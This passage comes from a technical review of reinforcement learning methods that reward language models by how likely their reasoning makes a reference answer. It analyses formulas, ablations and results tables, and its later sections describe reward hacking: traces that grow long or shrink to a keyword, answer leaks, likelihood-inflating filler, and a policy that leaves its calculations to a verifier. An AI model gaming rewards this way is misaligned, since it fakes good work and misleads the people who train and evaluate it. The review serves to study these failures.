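Unsound traces have an average likelihood of 0.21, so the theorem's condition holds. But guesses have the largest advantage. Once training has removed the traces that lead to other answers, guesses are the only unsound traces left, and $\beta$ is higher than $\alpha$.

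Wen and colleagues do find improvement in practice. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with a checker, and counted a solution only if another model judged both its reasoning and its answer correct. On hard mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works, the trained model did better whether it had one attempt or 1,024. In the puzzle experiments, influence and clarity rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Outcome rewards therefore seem most likely to improve reasoning when the model can't succeed without reasoning well.

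### Checking validity separately

Prasad and colleagues score a reasoning chain separately for validity and informativeness. For validity, one model checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises and whether it contradicts anything earlier. For informativeness, another model measures how much each step raises the likelihood of the chain's own answer. The chain's score on each measure is the score of its worst step.

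The model's most probable solution to each GSM8K problem was right 17.3% of the time. Choosing among 20 sampled solutions by informativeness gave 18.7% accuracy, choosing by validity gave 19.6%, and using both gave 20.5%. The two scores therefore contain somewhat different information.

A validity check is much less reliable in practice than in principle, where it should catch the crossed-out sixes, the wrong triangle formula and the unsupported guess. On solutions with human-marked errors, the validity score had a correlation of 0.25 with logical errors (an AUC of about 0.63). Its correlation with arithmetic errors was 0.24, lower than the informativeness score's 0.32, because the validity model wasn't designed to calculate. The method also doesn't help with necessary steps that have no gain. The worst step sets the score, so the correct statement about 391 could make the whole chain look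 uninformative.

Nie and colleagues use a similar check in training. When the final answer is correct, each sentence of the trace gets +1 if a detector finds that the passage supports it and −1 otherwise. A supported sentence loses some of its reward if it closely repeats an earlier one. They call this an "information gain penalty", but it measures how similar sentences are, not likelihood gain or entropy reduction. The method also cuts traces at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there.

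With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Answer accuracy, measured by word overlap, rose from 44.9% to 62.3%. Removing the repetition-based penalty lowered accuracy to 61.1%, while removing the resampling lowered it to 54.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from the penalty. The method repairs unsupported claims about a passage, but it requires a passage, a detector and an answer checker. The detector also can't determine whether a chain of supported sentences forms a valid argument.

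### Predicting the answer from the trace alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to predict the reference answer without seeing the question. The model reads the question and writes a trace. The program then removes the question and scores the answer from the trace:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid z) - \log \pi_0(y^* \mid z_0)$$

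$\pi_0$ is the original model, and $z_0$ is a trace it wrote for the same question. The scorer gets information about the question only through $z$, so the model can't answer directly from the question without using its trace.

Their comparison model has access to the question during scoring, as in ordinary reference-likelihood training. This makes the comparison one of the few direct tests of how such training affects a model's reliance on its reasoning. After training, they damaged the traces by deleting tokens, cutting off either end, or replacing characters or digits. The last two columns show how many more points of accuracy the trace-only model lost than the comparison model.

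| Test | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy from the trace alone | Extra loss, all kinds of damage | Extra loss, changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 | −0.4 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| GSM8K | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Addition of 15 numbers | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 | −4.3 |

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When the trace was damaged, the trace-only model lost an average of 8.9 points more than the comparison model, which Viteri and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on the reasoning. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the comparison model can still read the intact question. Changing digits is the closest of these tests to changing a calculation, and on GSM8K it hurt the trace-only model slightly less than the comparison model. The results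 show that the trace carries necessary information, but they are weak evidence that the trace-only model follows the trace's arithmetic more closely.

The traces did improve in some cases. Before training, the model listed the numbers in an addition problem and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it added them one at a time. The trained model's traces also made the answers easier for other models, including GPT-2, to predict, so the traces were probably not a code that only the trained model could use.

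A trace that says only "The answer is 64" would let any reader predict that answer. Removing the question from the reader's input doesn't prevent bare guesses, errors that cancel out or false rules that happen to give the right answer. Viteri and colleagues argue that hard problems force the model to use the trace for computation. They claim that the trace is sufficient for the answer, not that it reflects how the model found it, and they leave human evaluation to future work.

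### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing comparisons with human labels only partly answer the question. The PRM800K test by Ton and colleagues used solutions from a model that had never trained on this reward. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the fall in a model's next-token entropy from one step to the next. Across five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, this measure separated correct steps from first errors no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53. The measure doesn't use the reference answer, so the result may not apply to likelihood gain.

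In a direct test, experts would label steps written by a model before and after training on reference likelihood. They would judge whether each step is valid and whether it is necessary, without knowing which model wrote it or how it scored. The experimenters would compute each step's gain with both the policy and a frozen scorer, and compare it with the gain from filler of the same length. They would also train a second copy of the model on the same questions with an answer checker, to see whether any change is specific to the likelihood reward. Both kinds of training would need several runs.

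The objection would be much weaker if, after training, likelihood gains still separated valid steps from invalid ones and the share of valid steps had risen. If the gains rose but the share of valid steps did not, training would have made answers more predictable without improving the reasoning. Labeling the steps would take a lot of expert work. Ren and colleagues used 21 experts to give 300 solutions one verdict each, and this experiment would need a verdict on every step.

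## Wording, length and prior likelihood of the reference answer

Even when a reasoning trace is sound, its score depends partly on how the reference answer is written. The model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. A long reference usually has a lower probability than a short one. Some answers, such as "yes" to a yes-or-no question, are likely before any reasoning. Researchers correct for these effects with averages, baselines, filters and weights, but some of the corrections cancel out during training.

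### Several wordings of one answer

Researchers knew about the wording problem from multiple-choice tests before anyone used these rewards. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studied models that answer by choosing the most probable option. Suppose the right answer is a computer, and the model gives "PC" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.20 and "radio" 0.25. If the options are "computer" and "radio", the model picks "radio", although "PC" and "computer" mean the same thing here and together have twice the probability of "radio". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition.

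Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability in the same kind of task without the question. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) writes it as

$$\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{domain})}{P(y \mid \text{domain})}$$

If "computer" has a probability of 0.02 without the question and "radio" has 0.05, the ratios are 10 and 5, so "computer" scores higher. Scoring by this ratio improved accuracy on a range of multiple-choice tests with every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model that Holtzman and colleagues tried. The method assumes that a wording that is rare without the question will be underrated to a similar degree with it. It doesn't add up the probabilities of synonyms.

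Competition from synonyms can't always change which option ranks first, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out. It can't do so if the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

A similar limit applies to two traces for the same question. If the reference has a likelihood of 0.80 after one trace and 0.10 after the other, the second trace could be better only if other correct wordings have a total probability of more than 0.70 after it. If the likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.02, a total of 0.03 on other correct wordings is enough for a tie. Surface-form competition is therefore most likely to mislead training on hard questions and early in training, when the reference is improbable after every trace.

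Larger models may not solve this problem. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice datasets. They turned each question and option into a statement and checked whether the model assigned the highest likelihood to the correct statement. Accuracy on this test changed little with model size, while accuracy on the same questions in an ordinary prompt rose sharply. Reference-likelihood rewards are closer to the second setup because they keep the question in the prompt, but a model that is better at answering questions isn't necessarily better at ranking sentences by likelihood.

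### Multiplying or averaging the token probabilities

In the RLPR paper, Yu and colleagues use two examples to argue for averaging token probabilities. A three-token reference answer has the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

| Summary | First trace | Second trace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
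| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.02 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage because a token may be improbable only because it is an unexpected synonym. Whether this is an advantage depends on the token. In the "breach of contract" example, the first word determines the whole answer, so a trace that raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the right answer five times as likely, but the mean barely increases.

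Partial credit also depends on how the answer is written. Yu and colleagues note that when the reference is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1, and they expect a graded reward to capture this. But Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time, so a trace that leads to 201 would usually get a much higher reward than one that leads to 199, even though both answers are equally close to 200. The first trace makes the first two digits of the reference likely, while the second makes even the first digit unlikely.

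Averaging was by far the most important of the three choices that Yu and colleagues tested in their ablation, with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version of RLPR | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without baseline subtraction | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without the filter on low-variance questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Sequence likelihood instead of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |
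| Model before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |

Training with the sequence likelihood as the reward left the model worse than it was at the start. It's unclear which formula this run used. The method section defines sequence likelihood as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but according to the discussion of the ablation, a tenfold change in one token's probability changes the reward tenfold, which is true only of the product.

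VeriFree also multiplies the token probabilities, but it improved on the starting model on both tests. Its references have fewer than seven tokens, while RLPR doesn't limit their length. The collapse therefore probably comes from multiplying probabilities over long references, where a single improbable token can push the reward close to zero.

Averaging the reference's token probabilities helps because it adds them instead of multiplying them, so no single token can dominate the reward. The correction for length has no effect within a question. Every trace is scored on the same reference, so dividing by the number of tokens scales all the rewards by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the number of tokens is redundant in GRPO.

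### Subtracting the no-reasoning score

To correct for answers that are likely from the start, RLPR subtracts the no-reasoning baseline. If $r$ is the mean-probability reward after a trace and $r'$ is the same average with no trace, the final reward is

$$\hat{r} = \min(1, \max(0,\, r - r'))$$

Yu and colleagues present this as a way to remove the influence of the question and the reference. But the group baseline already does that, because a constant shared by all the traces cancels ($\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation):

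$$\frac{(r_i - r') - (\bar{r} - r')}{s} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

In the full GRPO objective, as Yang and colleagues write it, the reward appears only in this advantage, so the subtraction cannot affect the objective in any other way. The subtraction would have an effect in RLPR's main equation, which shows a plain policy gradient without a group baseline, but according to the appendix, the experiments use GRPO by default.

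That leaves the limits of 0 and 1. The upper limit does nothing, since the difference between two averages of probabilities can't exceed 1. The lower limit does change the advantages. Suppose the no-reasoning score is 0.55 and four traces have these rewards:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-probability reward | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Advantage | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
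| Advantage after subtracting 0.55 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Advantage after also setting negative rewards to zero | 1.63 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

With the lower limit, the two traces that did worse than no reasoning both get zero reward, and the best trace gets more of the credit. If all four had scored below 0.55, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question, whereas without the limit it would learn to imitate the least harmful trace.

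This could explain part of the 2.7-point difference on TheoremQA, but the ablation removes the subtraction and the limit together, so it doesn't test the limit alone. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since it is about 20 of the test's 747 text questions and the paper gives only one score for each version.

By the same reasoning, other corrections matter for algorithms that subtract a group average but don't divide by the standard deviation, such as VeriFree, and for those that don't normalize within the group, such as REINFORCE++.

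| Correction, using one constant per question | GRPO | Group average, no division | No group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the constant | No effect | No effect | Changes the advantages |
| Divide by the constant | No effect | Changes how much the question counts | Changes the advantages |
| Subtract, then set negative rewards to zero | Can change the advantages | Can change the advantages | Changes the advantages |

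Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides by a constant, so it would also cancel in GRPO if a method applied it to a fixed reference answer. It works in their setting because the answer options are worded differently and so have different constants. Step rewards can also avoid the cancellation. IGPO, for example, subtracts the score measured after the previous search turn, which differs from trace to trace.

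### Dropping questions with little variation

Ordinary RLVR often skips questions that the policy always or never answers correctly. A probability has no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so in RLPR, Yu and colleagues use the standard deviation of each question's rewards instead. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if they are all very high or all very low, their standard deviation must be small. RLPR drops questions whose standard deviation is below a threshold, which follows a moving average because the typical spread changes during training.

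The baseline subtraction can also affect training through the filter. In the example with four traces, setting negative rewards to zero reduced the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.06. If the program applies the filter after this step, it will drop more questions on which reasoning rarely improves on the model's first guess. These would often include questions with predictable answers, so the subtraction and the filter together may correct for prior likelihood even though the subtraction alone doesn't.

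However, the spread also depends on the length of the reference. Suppose the reasoning affects the probability of only one token, which has a standard deviation of 0.30 across traces. The average probability over all tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.10 in a three-token reference and 0.001 in a 300-token reference. A shared threshold would keep the question with the short reference and probably drop the one with the long reference, although the reasoning matters equally in both.

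### Giving more weight to tokens that depend on the reasoning

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) address this dilution in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*. Their method, DRO, is meant for references of hundreds of tokens, such as a revised paragraph of a scientific paper. They estimate that the reasoning noticeably affects only 2–3% of the tokens in such references, and often less than 1% in contracts.

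In one example, the task was to revise a paragraph after another section had moved. One trace correctly worked out what to change, while another gave up. The plain sum of the reference answer's log-probabilities was higher with the trace that gave up, because the better trace made the token "2" less likely. Only three tokens in the reference varied much in likelihood between traces: "gives", "existing" and a full stop. None of them looks important on its own, so a list of keywords would have missed them.

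DRO finds these tokens by comparing traces. It samples several traces for a question and computes $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of the probability of reference token $j$ across them. The reward for trace $z_i$, which Xu and colleagues call the Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3), is a weighted average:

$$r_i = \sum_j w_j \,\mathrm{clip}\left(\pi(y^*_j \mid x, z_i, y^*_{<j}),\, \lambda_{\text{low}},\, \lambda_{\text{high}}\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega \sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \sigma_k}}$$

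The setting $\omega$, usually between 1 and 2, controls how much extra weight the varying tokens get. The clip function replaces very low and very high probabilities with fixed limits. Tokens whose probability stays above about 0.85 are predictable after any trace, and those below about 0.05 mostly reflect a difference in style, so small fluctuations in either group would only add noise.

The main problem with long references is noise, since GRPO would rescale even a tiny difference if everything else stayed constant. Suppose one token in a 300-token reference has a standard deviation of 0.30 and each of the others fluctuates independently by 0.02. The correlation between the plain average and the informative token is then 0.66, and it falls to 0.40 in a 1,200-token reference. With $\omega = 2$, the weights raise the 300-token correlation to 0.84. But if the other 299 tokens rise and fall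 together, for example because some traces suggest a more formal style, the correlation is only 0.05 without the weights and 0.09 with them.

The weights differ only modestly because the standard deviation of a probability can't be much more than 0.5. With $\omega = 2$, a token that varies as much as possible gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one that never varies, so much of the method's effect may come from clipping. Xu and colleagues report that values of $\omega$ above 4 can put nearly all the weight on a handful of tokens or even one. In a long reference, the published formula would concentrate the weight this much only at much higher values of $\omega$, so their code may measure the variation on a different scale.

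They compared the rewards on four tasks: revising scientific paragraphs (ParaRev), answering medical questions (RaR-Medicine), reviewing contracts (ContractNLI) and calculating from financial reports (FinQA). The first two columns show how often the trained model beat the starting model. ContractNLI uses an F1 score averaged over answer categories, and FinQA uses accuracy. The last row adds two filters, one based on written criteria and one based on variance. FinQA used only the variance filter because its short answers can be checked directly.

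| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with filters (FinQA: variance filter only) | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

On all four tasks, R3's lead over the average probability is smaller than either the gain from using probabilities instead of their logarithms or the gain from the filters. Logarithms do badly because when a token's probability is below 0.01, a negligible change in it can swing the logarithm between −4 and −25 nats. R3's clearer advantage is training speed. It matched the average probability's best result in 96 steps instead of 288 on ParaRev, and in 320 instead of 384 on FinQA, where the answers are short.

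The weighting looked more important in an earlier version of the paper. There, a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 61.7% on FinQA before training on that dataset, 63.0% after training with an unweighted reward, 67.1% with R3 and 68.0% with a reward for correct answers. The starting score differs from the one in the later version, so the setup must have changed.

The criteria filter uses yes-or-no criteria that the model writes for each question. The program rejects a whole group of traces if no answer in it meets one of the criteria, or if the traces with the highest rewards meet too few of them. Without this check, the model sometimes stopped revising the ParaRev paragraphs and still received high rewards.

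The weighting doesn't solve the problem of wording, because R3 gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies across traces, and that variation may come from the traces' vocabulary as well as their reasoning. If some traces lead to "breach of contract" and others to "contract breach", the probability of "breach" as the first token will vary a lot, and R3 will give that token more weight.

### Comparing scores across questions

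Comparing traces for the same question is fairly safe because the reference answer's length, wording and prior likelihood are the same for every trace. Comparing scores between questions is riskier because these properties vary. For example, a mean probability of 0.6 may be poor for a yes-or-no answer but excellent for a paragraph.

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, measured this problem with two versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Each version generated 100 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and scored them by likelihood. With the answers to all the problems pooled, the geometric mean of the token probabilities had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.25 for the base model and −0.15 for the instruction-tuned one. The instruction-tuned model therefore tended to give wrong answers higher scores, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to fluent, formulaic answers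 that receive high probability whether or not they are correct.

They also tested the product of the probabilities raised to the fourth power, which ranks answers in the same order as the plain product. For the instruction-tuned model, this score's correlation with correctness was 0.49 on all problems but only 0.15 on those where fewer than half the answers were correct. The product tends to be higher for short answers, and its high overall correlation came mostly from easy problems. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of a positive verdict as the score, the correlations were about 0.47 and 0.22.

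Cheng and colleagues conclude that likelihood scores are, at best, comparable only between answers to the same question. Even then, the geometric mean was a weak guide to ranking the base model's answers and almost useless for the instruction-tuned model's. But they scored the models' own answers, which varied in length and wording. A fixed reference answer removes that variation within a question but not between questions, so their conclusion that scores aren't comparable between questions applies more directly to reference likelihood than their within-question results do.

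Changing the length correction can also change comparisons between models. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) examined how well two models' probabilities matched their accuracy on biomedical classification. One model looked better with summed log-probabilities and the other with the average per token. The experiment was exploratory, and adjusting the sharpness of each model's probabilities separately for each scoring rule might remove the reversal.

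GRPO avoids most comparisons between questions, but filtering all questions by the same threshold reintroduces them. DRO's variance filter reduces the effect of length by averaging the standard deviations of only the 10% of reference tokens that vary most. A long reference with a few informative tokens is therefore more likely to pass than under RLPR's filter. Xu and colleagues applied this measure to their larger datasets before training and kept only 12.5% to 18% of the questions, including some with little variation so as not to lose all the hard ones.

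## Models that score their own reasoning, and how the score can be gamed

Likelihood scores also depend on which model computes them. In VeriFree, RLPR and the method of Piao and Park, the policy scores its own traces, so the scorer changes with every update. If the likelihood of the reference answer "breach of contract" rises from 0.05 to 0.40 during training, the policy may be reasoning better. It may also have learned the reference answer and now give it a high probability after any trace. Or its traces may contain something that raises this model's score but wouldn't help another reader.

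### What the gradient can favour

When the policy scores its own reasoning, the gradient of the average reward has a reasoning term and a reference answer term, as in VeriFree. The reasoning term reinforces any trace that scores highly, whether it contains better reasoning or merely raises the score. The reference answer term can teach the model the answer itself.

If learning the answer adds 1 nat to the log-probability after every trace in a group, the group baseline cancels the gain, so no trace gets an advantage from it. But learning the answer still raises the average reward, and it can shrink the differences between traces that the reasoning term depends on. *BOW* (2025) proves that these differences disappear for an ideal scorer that sees both the context and the trace. Such a scorer can already predict everything the context determines, so every trace gets the same reward and the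 expected gradient for the reasoning is zero. BOW's main scorer therefore doesn't see the context separately.

Training with the reference answer term can also teach the model something useful. When Viteri and colleagues removed the term from their trace-only method, average accuracy on five tests fell from 66.6% to 62.0%, and accuracy on adding fifteen random numbers fell from 98% to 81%. Memorized answers can't explain the drop in addition accuracy, because the numbers are random. Training with the term probably taught the model to read the total from its own trace. On GSM8K, however, removing the term raised accuracy from 57.1% to 62.2%.

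Leaving out the reference answer term only partly separates the policy from the scorer, because they still share weights. An update that changes the traces therefore also changes the answer probabilities.

### Current, lagged and frozen scorers

A lagged copy or a frozen model removes the reference answer term, since training doesn't update the scorer directly.

| Scorer | What it prevents | What it costs |
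|---|---|---|
| Current policy | A mismatch between the policy's reasoning and an outdated scorer | The reward changes as the policy learns |
| Lagged copy | Sudden changes in the reward | A second set of weights, and the copy eventually learns what the policy has learned |
| Frozen model | Any change in the score of a given trace | A second model, whose weaknesses stay the same throughout training |

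A frozen scorer doesn't rule out memorization. A policy that sees the same question many times could learn that the answer is 64 and write it in the first line of the trace, where any scorer can read it.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, argue for a frozen scorer because the reward can drift when the scorer changes with the policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask users about ambiguous questions. The reward for each clarifying question was the likelihood gain from the user's reply, computed by a frozen model. On questions about financial tables, the F1 score rose from 0.581 before reinforcement learning to 0.795 after. But the training also rewarded correct final answers and asking only when a question was ambiguous, so the rise doesn't show how much the frozen scorer contributed.

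*LoopRPT* tests a slowly updated teacher, a fixed teacher and no teacher on models that reason by looping their internal state. The teacher is a copy of the model. The slowly updated teacher gave the best results, and removing the teacher gave the worst. *LoopRPT* suggests that a fixed teacher limits the model to patterns its starting version already had. But the teacher supplies both a baseline and a KL penalty, and removing it removes both, so the experiment doesn't compare three scorers of the same trace.

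A frozen scorer can become outdated if the policy moves too far from it. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade exam answers, compares the policy's probability distribution over marks with that of a frozen copy at each step. Over 200 test traces, the average KL divergence between them was only 0.026 nats. Ordinary GRPO moved the policy about twice as far from the copy, and the gap grew later in the trace.

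### NOVER

In *NOVER*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) use a lagged scorer, which they call a proxy. They argue that a frozen scorer, as used in an earlier method for writing stories, can diverge from the policy. The proxy and the policy start from the same weights, and every 100 steps the proxy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's. This is about as fast as the updates to the lagged copy that supplies the no-reasoning baseline in the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues. The proxy and the policy differ only in a small set of added weights, about 0.4% of the total, so keeping both takes little extra memory. Computing the rewards takes about 5% of the training time.

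The proxy $\pi_p$ computes a modified perplexity of the reference answer after each trace:

$$P(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\log \pi_p(y^* \mid x, z)}{|y^*|\,N(|z|)}\right), \qquad N(|z|) = \max(1,\, 1 + \log |z|)$$

Here $|y^*|$ and $|z|$ are the lengths of the answer and the trace in tokens. The formula favours long traces, although Liu and colleagues describe $N$ as a correction for length bias. If the reference has an average log-probability of −1 per token after both a 100-token trace and a 1,000-token trace, the perplexities are 1.20 and 1.13 respectively. The longer trace ranks higher even though the answer is no more likely after it. The two traces would tie if the average after the longer one fell to −1.41.

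The reward depends only on a trace's rank, because perplexity differences varied too much in size between samples and made training unstable. For tasks with objectively correct answers, the trace with the lowest perplexity gets 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, the rewards are evenly spaced, so four traces get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Ranking stops an extreme score from dominating an update. But one trace always gets the top reward, even if all of them make the reference answer extremely unlikely or the differences between them are negligible. Filler that gives a small but consistent advantage would then get the same reward as good reasoning that gives a large one.

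An efficiency reward counters the preference for length. It equals the share of the other traces that are both longer and worse at predicting the reference, so a short trace earns nothing unless it predicts the reference better than at least one longer trace. A badly formatted output receives no rank or efficiency reward.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on seven datasets covering general reasoning, story writing, social understanding and translation. A Gemini model graded the open-ended answers. The table also includes two of their separate comparisons. One uses WebInstruct, a set of general questions, and the other uses FANToM, where some questions rest on false premises.

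| Method | Seven datasets (3B) | Seven datasets (7B) | WebInstruct (7B) | FANToM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.2 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 14.6 |
| Prompted to reason | 27.6 | 34.6 | 29.2 | 19.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 38.9 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| Training with a model verifier | | | 30.0 | |
| NOVER | 39.4 | 47.3 | 36.6 | 23.4 |

The NOVER paper's main result is that NOVER beat a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 7.7 points. But the distilled model averaged slightly higher on the three general reasoning datasets, at 46.4 against 45.5. The NOVER models had also trained on examples from each dataset. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size averaged 46.4 across all seven datasets, less than a point behind NOVER.

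The WebInstruct comparison supports scoring a reference answer instead of judging the policy's answer. One policy learned to sketch the first steps and leave the rest of the calculation to the verifier, which finished it and then approved the answer. With a lenient general-purpose judge, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to give vague answers and scored only 3.8%.

FANToM shows a disadvantage of never training on the reference answer directly. Some of its questions are about what a person thinks of a conversation they missed, and the right response is that the person doesn't know. Fine-tuning teaches the model this type of response. NOVER can only reinforce traces the model already generates, and the base model's traces rarely include the possibility that a question is unanswerable.

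### Explosion and collapse

Liu and colleagues found two kinds of reward hacking when they trained with only the format and rank rewards. In "reasoning explosion", the outputs became too long and garbled. In "reasoning collapse", the reasoning trace shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. Liu and colleagues attribute the hacking to a mismatch between the proxy and the changing policy.

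Updating the proxy reduced both problems, though explosions still sometimes occurred. The efficiency reward and the rule for badly formatted outputs let training recover, but the failures occasionally returned. With everything combined, training was reportedly stable for more than 200,000 steps.

The published ablation tracks output length, not accuracy or the score from an independent model. It shows that the full recipe avoids two visible failures, but it can't detect normal-length traces that mainly serve to raise the proxy's score. The mismatch may not be the only cause of the explosion in length, since the perplexity formula itself favours long traces.

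### Stated and listed answers

A policy can raise its score by naming possible answers early in the trace. Whether listing several answers helps depends on the reward. Suppose the policy assigns equal probability to four answers. If it commits to one, the scorer gives that answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. If it lists all four, each gets 0.25.

| Trace | Average probability reward | Average log-probability reward |
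|---|---|---|
| Commits to one answer | 0.25 | −3.46 |
| Lists all four | 0.25 | −1.39 |

Both policies would answer correctly a quarter of the time. The probability reward scores them equally, but the log-probability reward strongly favours the list because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Published thoughts from pretraining list likely continuations, but there seems to be no count of how often training on reference answers produces such lists. The evidence for leaked answers is stronger when the model sees the answer before writing the trace, as guide models do in variational training.

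Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, penalize answer leaks in a related setting. Their 4-billion-parameter model, ReQueR, rewrites a question so that another model can solve it more easily. ReQueR can cheat by putting the answer in the rewritten question, so a judge model computes the reference answer's perplexity before and after the rewrite. The rewrite loses 1 point if perplexity falls more than fivefold.

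The penalty catches paraphrased leaks that string matching would miss. For a problem whose answer is 7, adding "The answer equals $2^3 - 1$" lowered the perplexity from 35.81 to 2.05, a factor of 17.5. In a test with planted leaks, the penalty caught 86.8% of them at the chosen threshold, but only about half at a threshold of ten. Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly early in training and later declined, and the final scores of three solver models on two mathematics tests were 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with it.

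The same penalty wouldn't work on reasoning traces, because a good trace should make the answer much easier to predict. In the coat example, the full solution raises the probability of "64" from 0.10 to 0.90, so the answer's perplexity falls by a factor of nine and the penalty would apply. Checking one step at a time doesn't help, because the bare guess "It's probably 64" also lowers perplexity by a factor of nine, while the valid third step, which raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60, lowers it by a factor of twelve. The penalty also misses leaks of answers that are already easy to predict. If "yes" starts with a probability of 0.50, its perplexity is 2 and can't fall by more than half.

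### Filler and likelihood inflation

Text that adds no reasoning can still make the reference easier to predict, for example by matching its style or vocabulary. One published NOVER example compares two reasoning traces for a question about how the body eliminates cholesterol, where the reference answer names the "gastrohepatic cycle". Liu and colleagues call the trace with the lower perplexity clearly superior, but it wrongly says that the small intestine converts cholesterol into bile acids. The other trace correctly says that the liver does this, though it gets the effect of fibre wrong. The lower-perplexity trace also repeats the term "gastrohepatic cycle", which may have contributed to its better score, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of that repetition.

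A control of the same length would help separate the effect of content from that of filler. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) uses one in a benchmark where a model forecasts hidden text. A fixed, separate scorer measures how much the forecast raises the hidden text's likelihood compared with a control with the same token budget. Training studies rarely include such a control, so there is little direct evidence on how much of a reference-likelihood reward comes from filler.

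The clearest measurements of inflation come from a related problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The models learned to satisfy the constraints while barely answering the request. Yoon and colleagues then added a small bonus for the likelihood that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to the trained model's own response, given the request without the constraints. The results below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality from 1 to 10.

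| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Checker and bounded bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus replaced short, evasive answers with long, predictable, repetitive ones. Only 17.7% of the two-token sequences in these answers were unique, compared with 71.3% before training. Freezing the scorer didn't prevent this. Training with the checker alone had already reduced quality to 2.16, so the bonus isn't responsible for the whole decline.

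The remedy was a bounded version, called CALIF, that gives no reward to a response more likely than the starting model's ordinary answer to the request. Reference likelihood has no equally natural upper limit, because sound reasoning may make a short reference answer almost certain.

### What a fixed reference prevents

Defenders of reference likelihood can reply that Yoon and colleagues rewarded text that the policy generated itself. Repeating a phrase makes the next repetition likely, but it doesn't normally make a reference answer such as "breach of contract" likely. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about NOVER. They write that using the policy as the proxy doesn't make it both athlete and referee, because the reference answer is objective.

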